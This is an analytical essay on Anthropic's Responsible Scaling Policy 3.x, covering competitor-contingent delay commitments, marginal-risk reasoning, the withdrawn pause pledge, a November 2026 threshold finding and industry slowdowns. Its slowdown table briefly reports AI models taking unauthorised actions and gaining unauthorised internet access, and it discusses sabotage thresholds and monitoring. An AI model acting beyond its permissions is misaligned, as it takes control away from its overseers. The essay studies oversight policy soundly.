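*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced Anthropic's "competitor-contingent commitments". They are in Appendix A, which in version 3.4 describes three scenarios, two of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

**Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry, that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead.

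Anthropic's lead therefore limits how long it would have to delay. If it is four months ahead, its rivals keep up their pace, and it considers a lead of less than one month insignificant, it would have to wait at most three months, even if it still had no strong argument for safety by then. Such a lead may also be rare. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). With gaps that small, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor will catch up soon.

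One of Anthropic's commitments applies when competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic must have strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then promises that its own highly capable models will meet or exceed these competitors' overall level of risk reduction, as far as it can tell. It will delay development and deployment until they do.

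The word "every" makes this promise hard to trigger, because one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If Anthropic were 90% sure that each of three rivals was careful, and its doubts about them were independent, it would be only 73% sure that all three were (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The **general upleveling** scenario requires only one competitor and applies whether or not anyone has a highly capable model. Anthropic must have strong evidence that the competitor has a safeguard significantly better than its own equivalent, and that Anthropic could introduce the same improvement at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic then promises "a significant effort" to match or beat the competitor's standard, but not necessarily to delay anything.

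The cost condition could exclude many safeguards. If a rival's safeguard depended on chips the rival designed itself, for instance, Anthropic might have to spend far more to get the same protection, in which case the promise would not apply. It is also unclear whether a slowdown counts as a safeguard. If a rival held back a model for two months to improve its security, Anthropic could reasonably read the clause as covering the security improvements but not the delay.

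Under its upleveling promise, Anthropic plans to match competitors that have strong safety measures, but it won't delay if it makes a considerable effort and fails. When all the relevant competitors have strong measures, however, Anthropic has to delay until it matches them. In his commentary on the policy, thezvi writes that Anthropic won't let a failed effort to match competitors delay it, which is true only of the upleveling promise.

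No scenario in Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay when a rival has a highly capable model with weak safeguards. This may be the most dangerous situation, and it is the one in which Anthropic thinks pausing alone could do harm. Any pause would then be Anthropic's choice. The company clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and the current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, even where Appendix A doesn't require it.

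### Whether Anthropic has a highly capable model

Anthropic may already have met the condition that both delay promises share. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

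The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting progress to double as well as by observing it. But they make it hard to tell whether Appendix A applies, because Anthropic defines "highly capable" as a property of a model and didn't identify one in its filing. The scenario in which Anthropic leads covers a model that the company "will imminently develop", which might fit a determination based on future models, but Anthropic didn't disclose which models it meant or when it expected them. It was also still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold.

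Even if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, it would have to delay only if it also had clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors were safe. Without either, it could go ahead under the measures it has promised to take regardless of what its rivals do.

### The reversed default

Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors lacked similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two designs can lead to the same result when Anthropic knows what its competitors are doing, but they differ when it doesn't.

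| What Anthropic can establish | October 2024 design | Current design |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is at the threshold with weak safeguards | May lower its required safeguards | Follows its own company plan |
| All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Keeps its required safeguards | Matches them or delays |
| No rival is close | Keeps its required safeguards | Makes a strong argument for safety or delays |
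| Nothing clear about its rivals | Keeps its required safeguards | Uses its best judgement |

The last row probably matters most, because Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to determine whether a scenario applies. Under the old design, Anthropic could relax the stronger requirements only if it had evidence that rivals were careless, so uncertainty left the requirements in place. Now it has to do more only if it has evidence that rivals are careful or far behind.

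Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required, at a minimum, security against theft by state-level attackers for any model able to accelerate AI progress dramatically. At a similar threshold, Anthropic now recommends such security for the whole industry but doesn't commit to it unilaterally. The new policy therefore wouldn't require this security if Anthropic couldn't tell how well its rivals protected their models, whereas the old one would have.

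The old default was weaker than it appears in the table, because Anthropic decided for itself whether a rival's safeguards were equivalent to its own. But using the old clause still required a visible step and an explanation. Under the current design, Anthropic can leave the stronger safeguards aside by not finding that a scenario applies, and Appendix A does not require it to announce that it has considered the question.

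### How small additions make a large risk

The argument for lowering safeguards when rivals are careless is based on marginal risk, the risk one developer adds to what already exists. If terrorists can already get help from another company's model, the reasoning goes, one more such model makes little difference. This can be true of every company's model at once, even when the total risk is large.

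Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a group tries to build a biological weapon with the help of AI. The group needs an AI model without effective safeguards, and each model of this kind gives it a 60% chance of success. If one model fails to help, the group tries the next, whose chance of success is independent of the first. With *n* unguarded models available, the yearly risk of an AI-assisted attack is:

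10% × (1 − 0.4ⁿ)

| Unguarded models | Total yearly risk | Added by the last model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00% | 6.00 points |
| 2 | 8.40% | 2.40 points |
| 3 | 9.36% | 0.96 points |
| 4 | 9.74% | 0.38 points |
| 5 | 9.90% | 0.15 points |

With five companies in the market, each can correctly conclude that its own model adds only about 0.15 percentage points to the risk from the other four. These additions total less than one point, although the overall risk is almost 10%. In this example, the risk would fall from 9.90% to 9.74% if one company fixed its safeguards alone, and to zero if all five did.

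The result depends on the models being substitutes for one another. If each company's model could cause a separate disaster, for example by sabotaging that company's own research, making one model safe would remove a larger share of the total risk. Marginal reasoning is therefore more persuasive for the misuse of widely available models than for sabotage by a model inside a particular company.

The table also shows why such a clause gets easier to use as safeguards get worse. The second company to release an unguarded model would add 2.4 points, which OpenAI would presumably consider a meaningful increase. The fifth would add only 0.15 points and could argue that this was not meaningful. OpenAI's rule that it must stay safer than the rival would still limit how far it could weaken its safeguards, but Anthropic's 2024 clause had no such limit.

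### What Anthropic must disclose, and who approves

Anthropic doesn't rule out marginal reasoning in its current policy, but requires extra disclosure when two conditions hold. It must have determined that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it must be relying partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. Its Risk Report then has to cover four further subjects:

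- what Anthropic knows about how its models and safeguards, present and future, compare with those of its competitors
- how these comparisons affected its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers

In the example, the fifth company would have to discuss the 9.90% as well as its own 0.15 points. This is better than a clause that lets a company discuss only its own contribution. But the public may not see the whole discussion, since Anthropic can redact the published report to protect confidential business information.

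If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This requirement is probably the policy's strongest check on marginal-risk arguments, although Anthropic hasn't explained how approval would work for a model it deploys between two Risk Reports.

Anthropic's policy also leaves room for judgement about when these rules apply. The company needn't make the extra disclosures if it finds that the industry-wide risk is not high, and it doesn't need approval if marginal risk plays only a minor role. The policy has the Responsible Scaling Officer interpret such terms, so the officer may have to judge whether a decision needs anyone else's approval.

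Williams and Freund warn that an escape clause gives a company an incentive to argue that its marginal risk is small, even when it isn't. Anthropic's current procedure makes that argument more burdensome to use by requiring disclosures and a vote. It may also give Anthropic a reason to argue that the absolute risk is low, which would avoid both requirements.

### Who judges the rivals

Anthropic decides for itself whether its competitors are close behind and whether their safeguards are strong, and in each case one answer leaves it with fewer obligations. It has no duty to delay if it finds that a rival is about to catch up or that one relevant rival has weak safeguards, and it doesn't have to match a better safeguard that it considers too expensive. Outsiders can't easily check whether it makes these judgments honestly.

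An outside assessor can struggle to reach a firm answer even with much better access than a competitor would have. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report, Anthropic gave it a private version and extensive other data, whereas a competitor would have to rely on the public report. Zinner reports that METR used the private figures to calculate a 1.97-fold acceleration in AI progress, just under the doubling that defines the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

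People can also disagree about whether an argument for safety is "strong". In its February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May, with access to some private material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. If another company had made its restraint depend on Anthropic having a strong argument, it could have cited this review as a reason not to hold back.

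Competitors also can't expect to see the evidence that matters most. METR published a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing some of the material behind it, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Withholding this is sensible, but a rival whose own promise depended on Anthropic's progress would want to see the forecasts. Anthropic hopes that developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety, but demonstrating more may require them to reveal more confidential information.

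An outside assessor could see the private evidence and publish only its conclusion. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to this. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. But an assessor would need similar access to every company with a highly capable model before its conclusion could trigger the promise to match careful competitors.

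### Promises that wait for each other

Suppose labs A and B each promise to adopt strong safeguards once they have strong evidence that the other has done so. If both have weak safeguards today, neither condition is met, and both labs can keep their promises without ever changing anything. If both already had strong safeguards, the same promises would help keep them in place. As in the assurance game, a conditional promise can therefore protect existing cooperation but may fail to start it.

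A third lab makes this worse if the condition requires every lab to act. A and B may both be ready, but if C refuses, neither of them has to act. The least cooperative lab can then release the other two from their commitments, even if most of the danger comes from A and B.

Real companies appear to be waiting in this way. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow development without help from regulators. Each company's framework now treats some of the most demanding safeguards as measures for the whole industry.

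Anthropic's upleveling promise is a partial solution because a single improvement by one competitor is enough to trigger it. If lab A introduces a better jailbreak filter, lab B has to try to match it, and if B then finds a better way to monitor its models, A has to try to match that. The labs don't need an agreement, but both must have made the promise. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to adopt it because it supports a race to the top. It could spread cheap improvements quite well, but it would do little for safeguards that are expensive or take months to introduce, because neither lab would have to delay.

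For costly safeguards, the labs could make their promises depend on each other's signatures rather than actions. Each might agree to adopt a named safeguard on 1 March, provided that the other signs the same agreement by 1 February. Each can see whether the other has signed, and neither has to act first. They would still need a way to verify that the safeguard was in place in March, and a penalty if it was not.

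## Anthropic's 2026 withdrawal of its unilateral pause commitment

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections would "keep risks below acceptable levels" (quoted in Williams and Freund). It removed this language on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had reached the threshold at which the old and new policies differ most.

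### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could not deploy or even store a model past a capability threshold until the required safeguards were in place.

In version 3.0, Anthropic put two lists beside each threshold. One contains what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic promises to argue for the second list and to work on the unsolved technical problems in it, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table gives the lists from version 3.4.

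| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and propose policies for detecting such threats early | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with SL4 security |
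| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that models won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated AI research | Security research, central records of AI development, alignment tests and better red-teaming | A strong argument covering leading states, the developer's own staff and the models themselves, probably with SL4 security |

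The two lists are close for known weapons and misaligned systems. Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation in both cases but does not guarantee it. The gap is much wider for novel weapons and automated research, mainly because of SL4, the level of security that should stop an ordinary operation by a leading state's hackers. The old policy required this kind of protection before Anthropic could go ahead, but the protection is now only recommended.

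Williams and Freund list some smaller losses. Anthropic had promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It now recommends that the industry make a similar argument, but at a higher threshold. It used to specify safeguards two capability levels ahead, and now does so only one level ahead. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy without explaining why.

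Anthropic did not weaken any protection it was already using. It kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous reporting channel and the yearly outside check on procedure. It still promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. It replaced the pause commitment with the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

### Anthropic's reasons

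In the policy, Anthropic justifies the withdrawal mainly as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" and says it wants to be ready for it. The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals and on its lead doing more for safety than slower development would.

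In its February announcement, Anthropic also said that in 2023 it had hoped crossing a threshold would settle the argument about risk. It would apply its own safeguards, show the evidence to other companies and governments, and persuade them to act too. It hoped governments would be helping by the time the required safeguards became too demanding for one company.

This didn't happen, partly because the evidence was never clear enough. Anthropic was in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer rule out a biological risk but couldn't demonstrate one. Even a large laboratory trial that it supported didn't settle the matter. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

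In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either unilaterally. Staff preparing for the higher security level could gamble on long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

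Karnofsky also argues that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced a pause that was extremely damaging to the company and did the public little good. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

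This is a persuasive reason to change something, and an awkward one for a company to volunteer, because it means Anthropic's risk assessments were under the most pressure when outsiders most needed to rely on them. But Anthropic could instead have kept the penalty and let an independent body, rather than the people with the most to lose, decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties eventually judge such arguments for the whole industry.

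Karnofsky's explanation differs somewhat from the official one. He says the race to powerful AI isn't a coordination problem and that today's situation doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also see a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he presumably means that these companies wouldn't want a joint pause either. If he is right, promises between companies can't solve the problem, and only governments could restrain them all.

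### The dispute over the change

Williams and Freund worry that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the commitment would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while keeping it would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting high risk would have the same effect.

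Karnofsky replies that a pause might not have had that effect either. He thinks that Anthropic, unable to prove that the risk was high, would have looked "deluded and over-alarmist", and that its rivals would have found it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, and has written a private document about what they might be. But he doesn't trust anyone to specify those circumstances in advance well enough to make a commitment.

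Williams and Freund mostly agree with him. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used its escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last because they never thought a pause was likely, and because the escape clause would have rewarded the company for understating its own contribution to the risk. But they think Anthropic could have promised more in its place without having to fall behind, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

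It is also uncertain whether softer goals will motivate the company as well as the old requirements did. Karnofsky thinks they will. In his experience, the old policy worked mostly because everyone knew that its goals were public and had the leadership's support, and he expects people to try harder for a target they can reach. But the main success he cites, Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, was a condition of releasing a model. A critic commenting under his post doubts even this success, because he thinks people can jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of effort, though he says he hasn't looked into it for long.

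**Trust.** The same critic writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment and that he should hold the company to the thresholds. He therefore considers the change a broken promise, even though the text always allowed revisions. He had also told employees that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it, but he says they broadly dismissed this.

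Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that the commitment was binding. He asks people to judge a revision on its merits, and says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first policy had he known that people would treat loosening it as dishonourable. He had been arguing for the change since February 2025, so it was not made casually. Still, his argument is a better defence of changing a plan than of changing a promise, because a promise is useful to other people only if it is hard to take back. Karnofsky also writes that, even when the idea was new, he believed state-proof security was unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon, but thought it was still good to start by agreeing that such security was desirable. This is a reasonable way to set an aspiration, but employees were presenting it to outsiders as a commitment.

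Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so Williams and Freund fear that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Karnofsky hopes that other companies will adopt similar policies. He thinks a company with little interest in safety would have abandoned its pause commitment anyway once it became a burden.

There is no clear evidence so far that other developers have followed Anthropic in weakening their frameworks. Google has, if anything, tightened its own. OpenAI had its own reasons for rewriting its framework, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and has since added checks earlier in development. But these are only two of the eleven other companies with frameworks, and OpenAI's rewrite could still loosen some requirements, so it is too early to dismiss the concern that others will follow Anthropic.

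Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund say it "will effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic defends this by saying that no well-established organisations exist to review such reports. Karnofsky adds that a reviewer with access to secrets could criticise the company unfairly, and that Anthropic would struggle to answer without revealing those secrets. He concedes that the threshold for compulsory review should ideally be lower. Williams and Freund reply that promising to work with reviewers would have encouraged suitable organisations to form.

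Anthropic has since done more than its policy requires. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but did neither. But the review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

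The section on automated research is a better test of the criticism. In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public version wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the private one on the point that decides whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. An outside reviewer noticed this, but readers didn't learn of it for almost twelve weeks.

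If only collective action can keep AI safe, as Anthropic argues, it should be campaigning hard for regulation. Williams and Freund thought in March that it was doing less than this argument required, though they acknowledged the difficult politics. Anthropic has become more vocal since then. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in June that the company wanted AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

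The change may also have made regulation harder to pass. Karnofsky has found that policymakers are much more willing to require what developers already do than what nobody does. By that reasoning, a company that stops planning for SL4 security also makes a law requiring it less likely. He answers that companies weren't going to pause alone whatever their policies said, and that regulators should know they can't leave the matter to companies. Telling regulators this seems honest, but it helps only if legislators respond by requiring the safeguards rather than concluding that they are impractical.

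### The threshold finding of November 2026

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 and revised what it told investors about automated research twice in the next fifteen days. Zinner compares the three versions.

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** It wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and added that it had missed such an acceleration in the past.
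- **10 November:** It announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In its 9 November safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. It added that the model did not seem close to being able to replace Anthropic's research staff.

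METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, between the second and third versions. The assessment drew on extensive private data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main result was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

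In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion and had not seen the unredacted version. Her reading is plausible, but METR's range includes values well below two. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, and AI may already have been contributing during METR's baseline period. Because Anthropic relied on what it expected, it could declare the threshold met without deciding whether it had already observed a doubling.

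The finding partly supports Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Days before selling its shares, Anthropic made an admission that might have been extremely expensive under its old policy. But it had other reasons to be candid. A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in a prospectus, and METR had just published an estimate that made silence harder to defend.

### What the finding requires of Anthropic

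Version 3.4 attaches some duties to the automated research threshold and others to "highly capable" models, a label Anthropic applies to a model "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold." That definition is clear if the threshold describes what a model can do, as it did in version 3.0, when Anthropic had to determine that "a model could compress two years" of AI progress into one.

By July, Anthropic had rewritten the threshold so that the company can also meet it if AI progress as a whole is doubling, or if the company expects this to happen. A company's or industry's rate of progress may depend on several models, along with staff and computing power, so Anthropic can meet the threshold without any particular model having crossed it.

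The more natural reading is that the November finding doesn't make any existing model highly capable, and that Anthropic would have to reach a further conclusion about a particular model, either one it uses internally or one it has yet to build. One could argue that the models causing the acceleration are highly capable anyway, since Anthropic says it intends the threshold to reflect its definition of such models. But that wouldn't establish which models they are, and Anthropic has specifically excluded Mythos 5.2.

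| Provision of version 3.4 | What triggers it | Effect of the November finding |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss in the next Risk Report whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold and meets the matching industry standard | Publication of the report | Anthropic has to address the finding |
| Publish an analysis within 30 days | An internal model with significantly greater risks than any Anthropic has analysed publicly | None by itself |
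| Obtain a full outside review | A heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model | None until Anthropic identifies such a model |
| Delay because of a lead or careful rivals | A highly capable model that exists or is imminent, plus evidence about competitors | Possible, if Anthropic expects the model soon |
| Reach SL4-type security | Nothing, since this is a recommendation | None |

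The first row lists the most definite consequence. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by 14 February 2027, six months after the last. In it, Anthropic must explain whether it meets its own recommendations for automated research, including the one on security. It can proceed without meeting them if it explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

The plans listed beside the threshold include comprehensive records of AI development, systematic alignment tests and an outside review of Risk Reports. According to a footnote, this column only summarises commitments made elsewhere and creates no new ones, so the outside review is compulsory only under the conditions in the table. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request a review at any time, which may matter more in practice if Anthropic is slow to call any model highly capable.

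The consequences would have been much greater under the 2025 policy, which required security against state-level attackers at a similar threshold. That rule applied to models, so a forecast alone might not have triggered it. But when the expected model arrived, Anthropic would have had to provide the security, pause, or publicly use its escape clause. Under version 3.4, it could release the same model without doing any of these things, unless one of its competitor-contingent commitments applied.

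Anthropic broadened its threshold to recognise acceleration earlier, but the duties that depend on a particular model did not become any easier to trigger. If many models speed up research together and none stands out, Anthropic might go through a period of dramatic acceleration without ever having a "highly capable" model under this definition. It could fix this by naming the models behind any finding that the threshold has been met, or by making the threshold itself trigger outside review.

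### Criticism before the share sale

On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked Anthropic's "breakneck pursuit" of AI that can build itself. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, describe a public statement from the same day, led by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. Anthropic began selling its shares the next day and raised more than $81 billion.

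Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the Future of Life Institute. In general, it wants the industry to slow down together and holds that it can't usefully do so alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the same position in the October prospectus. On his reading, the company would accept embedded evaluators by itself but would limit the pace of development only if the whole industry did. He also reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Wanting a joint slowdown is consistent with racing until one happens, but investors are now funding the racing, which gives Anthropic another reason to conclude that the conditions for slowing down have not been met.

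## How well companies have kept voluntary commitments, and what happened when they slowed down alone

Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. This was at least the fifth time in 2026 that Anthropic or OpenAI had slowed down without waiting for rivals to do the same. These slowdowns are the closest thing to a real test of the claim that restraint has to be collective. The companies' record on their other promises also matters, because a joint promise improves on a unilateral one only if companies keep it.

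### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) wrote *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the framework, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement, so a company can see where it lost marks.

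Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The criteria cover finding, analysing and reducing risks, as well as governance, which means who decides and who checks the decision.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

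The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that copies the best existing practice on each criterion. If there were only two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 80% and 20% on them while another scored 20% and 60%, their averages would be 50% and 40%, but the ceiling would be 70%. For the real frameworks, the ceiling is 54% overall, three times the median. A company with the median score could triple it using only promises that some competitor has already made.

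The gap is widest in governance, even though companies can borrow practices from older industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Appointing a risk executive doesn't require a scientific advance or much money, and it won't make a company fall behind its rivals, so the collective action problem can't explain these low marks.

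Low marks in other areas are easier to excuse, because nobody has established methods for some of this work. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified, and all of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Their plans for loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do. Even without established methods, a company could at least state what probability of a catastrophe it would consider too high.

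SaferAI took its criteria largely from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also worked on the grading, so the scores partly measure how far the companies are from SaferAI's own ideal. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The grades also predate the 2026 revisions, including Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment.

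### Whether companies do what they promised

A company can write a good safety framework and still fail to keep its commitments. Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework, but for almost a year it failed to run its biological weapons classifiers on contractors' conversations. A company with a low score may keep all its commitments because it has made so few.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that had accepted eight commitments the White House negotiated in 2023. They wrote a detailed scoring guide for each commitment and looked for public evidence that the companies had kept it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

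The companies scored highest on content provenance, marking AI-generated material so that people can trace where it came from. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Part of this difference probably arises because the study scored what companies disclosed, and a company has good reason to publicize a watermark but may keep its security measures private to avoid helping attackers. A company that scored zero hadn't disclosed relevant measures, but its weights could still be well protected. The study is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders can't check whether companies kept the security promise than that companies broke it.

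Some failures are clearer, and several involve late or missing documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, which describes a model's tests and limitations. Google explained that the release was experimental. That August, *Time* magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without this kind of safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but missed the deadline without comment and published the revision in August.

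These lapses are minor compared with training a dangerous model, but they are informative because the promises were easy to keep. Competition may have made Google unwilling to delay the launch until its model card was ready, but it didn't stop the company from writing the card sooner. If companies miss deadlines for publishing documents, outsiders have less reason to expect them to keep a promise that could make them fall behind the frontier.

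It can also be hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute mattered more than earlier ones because California can now fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may even encourage vague frameworks, since a promise to act only "as appropriate" is hard to violate.

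Companies can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. They recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, because outsiders otherwise can't tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic publishes a log, and it explained its February 2026 rewrite at length. That made the retreat easier to criticise, which may be why other companies don't do the same.

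### Five slowdowns in 2026

The 2026 slowdowns differed in what they stopped, and most of them left a good deal of work running.

| Slowdown | What stopped | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring | General access to Mythos-class models | About two months | The model's hacking ability |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability |
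| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by its models |
| OpenAI, autumn | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model's unauthorised internet access |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | Security of the weights and quality of alignment |

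Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused general releases of new frontier models and restricted its staff's use of one.

### Mythos and the value of being first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a model equally good at finding them. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

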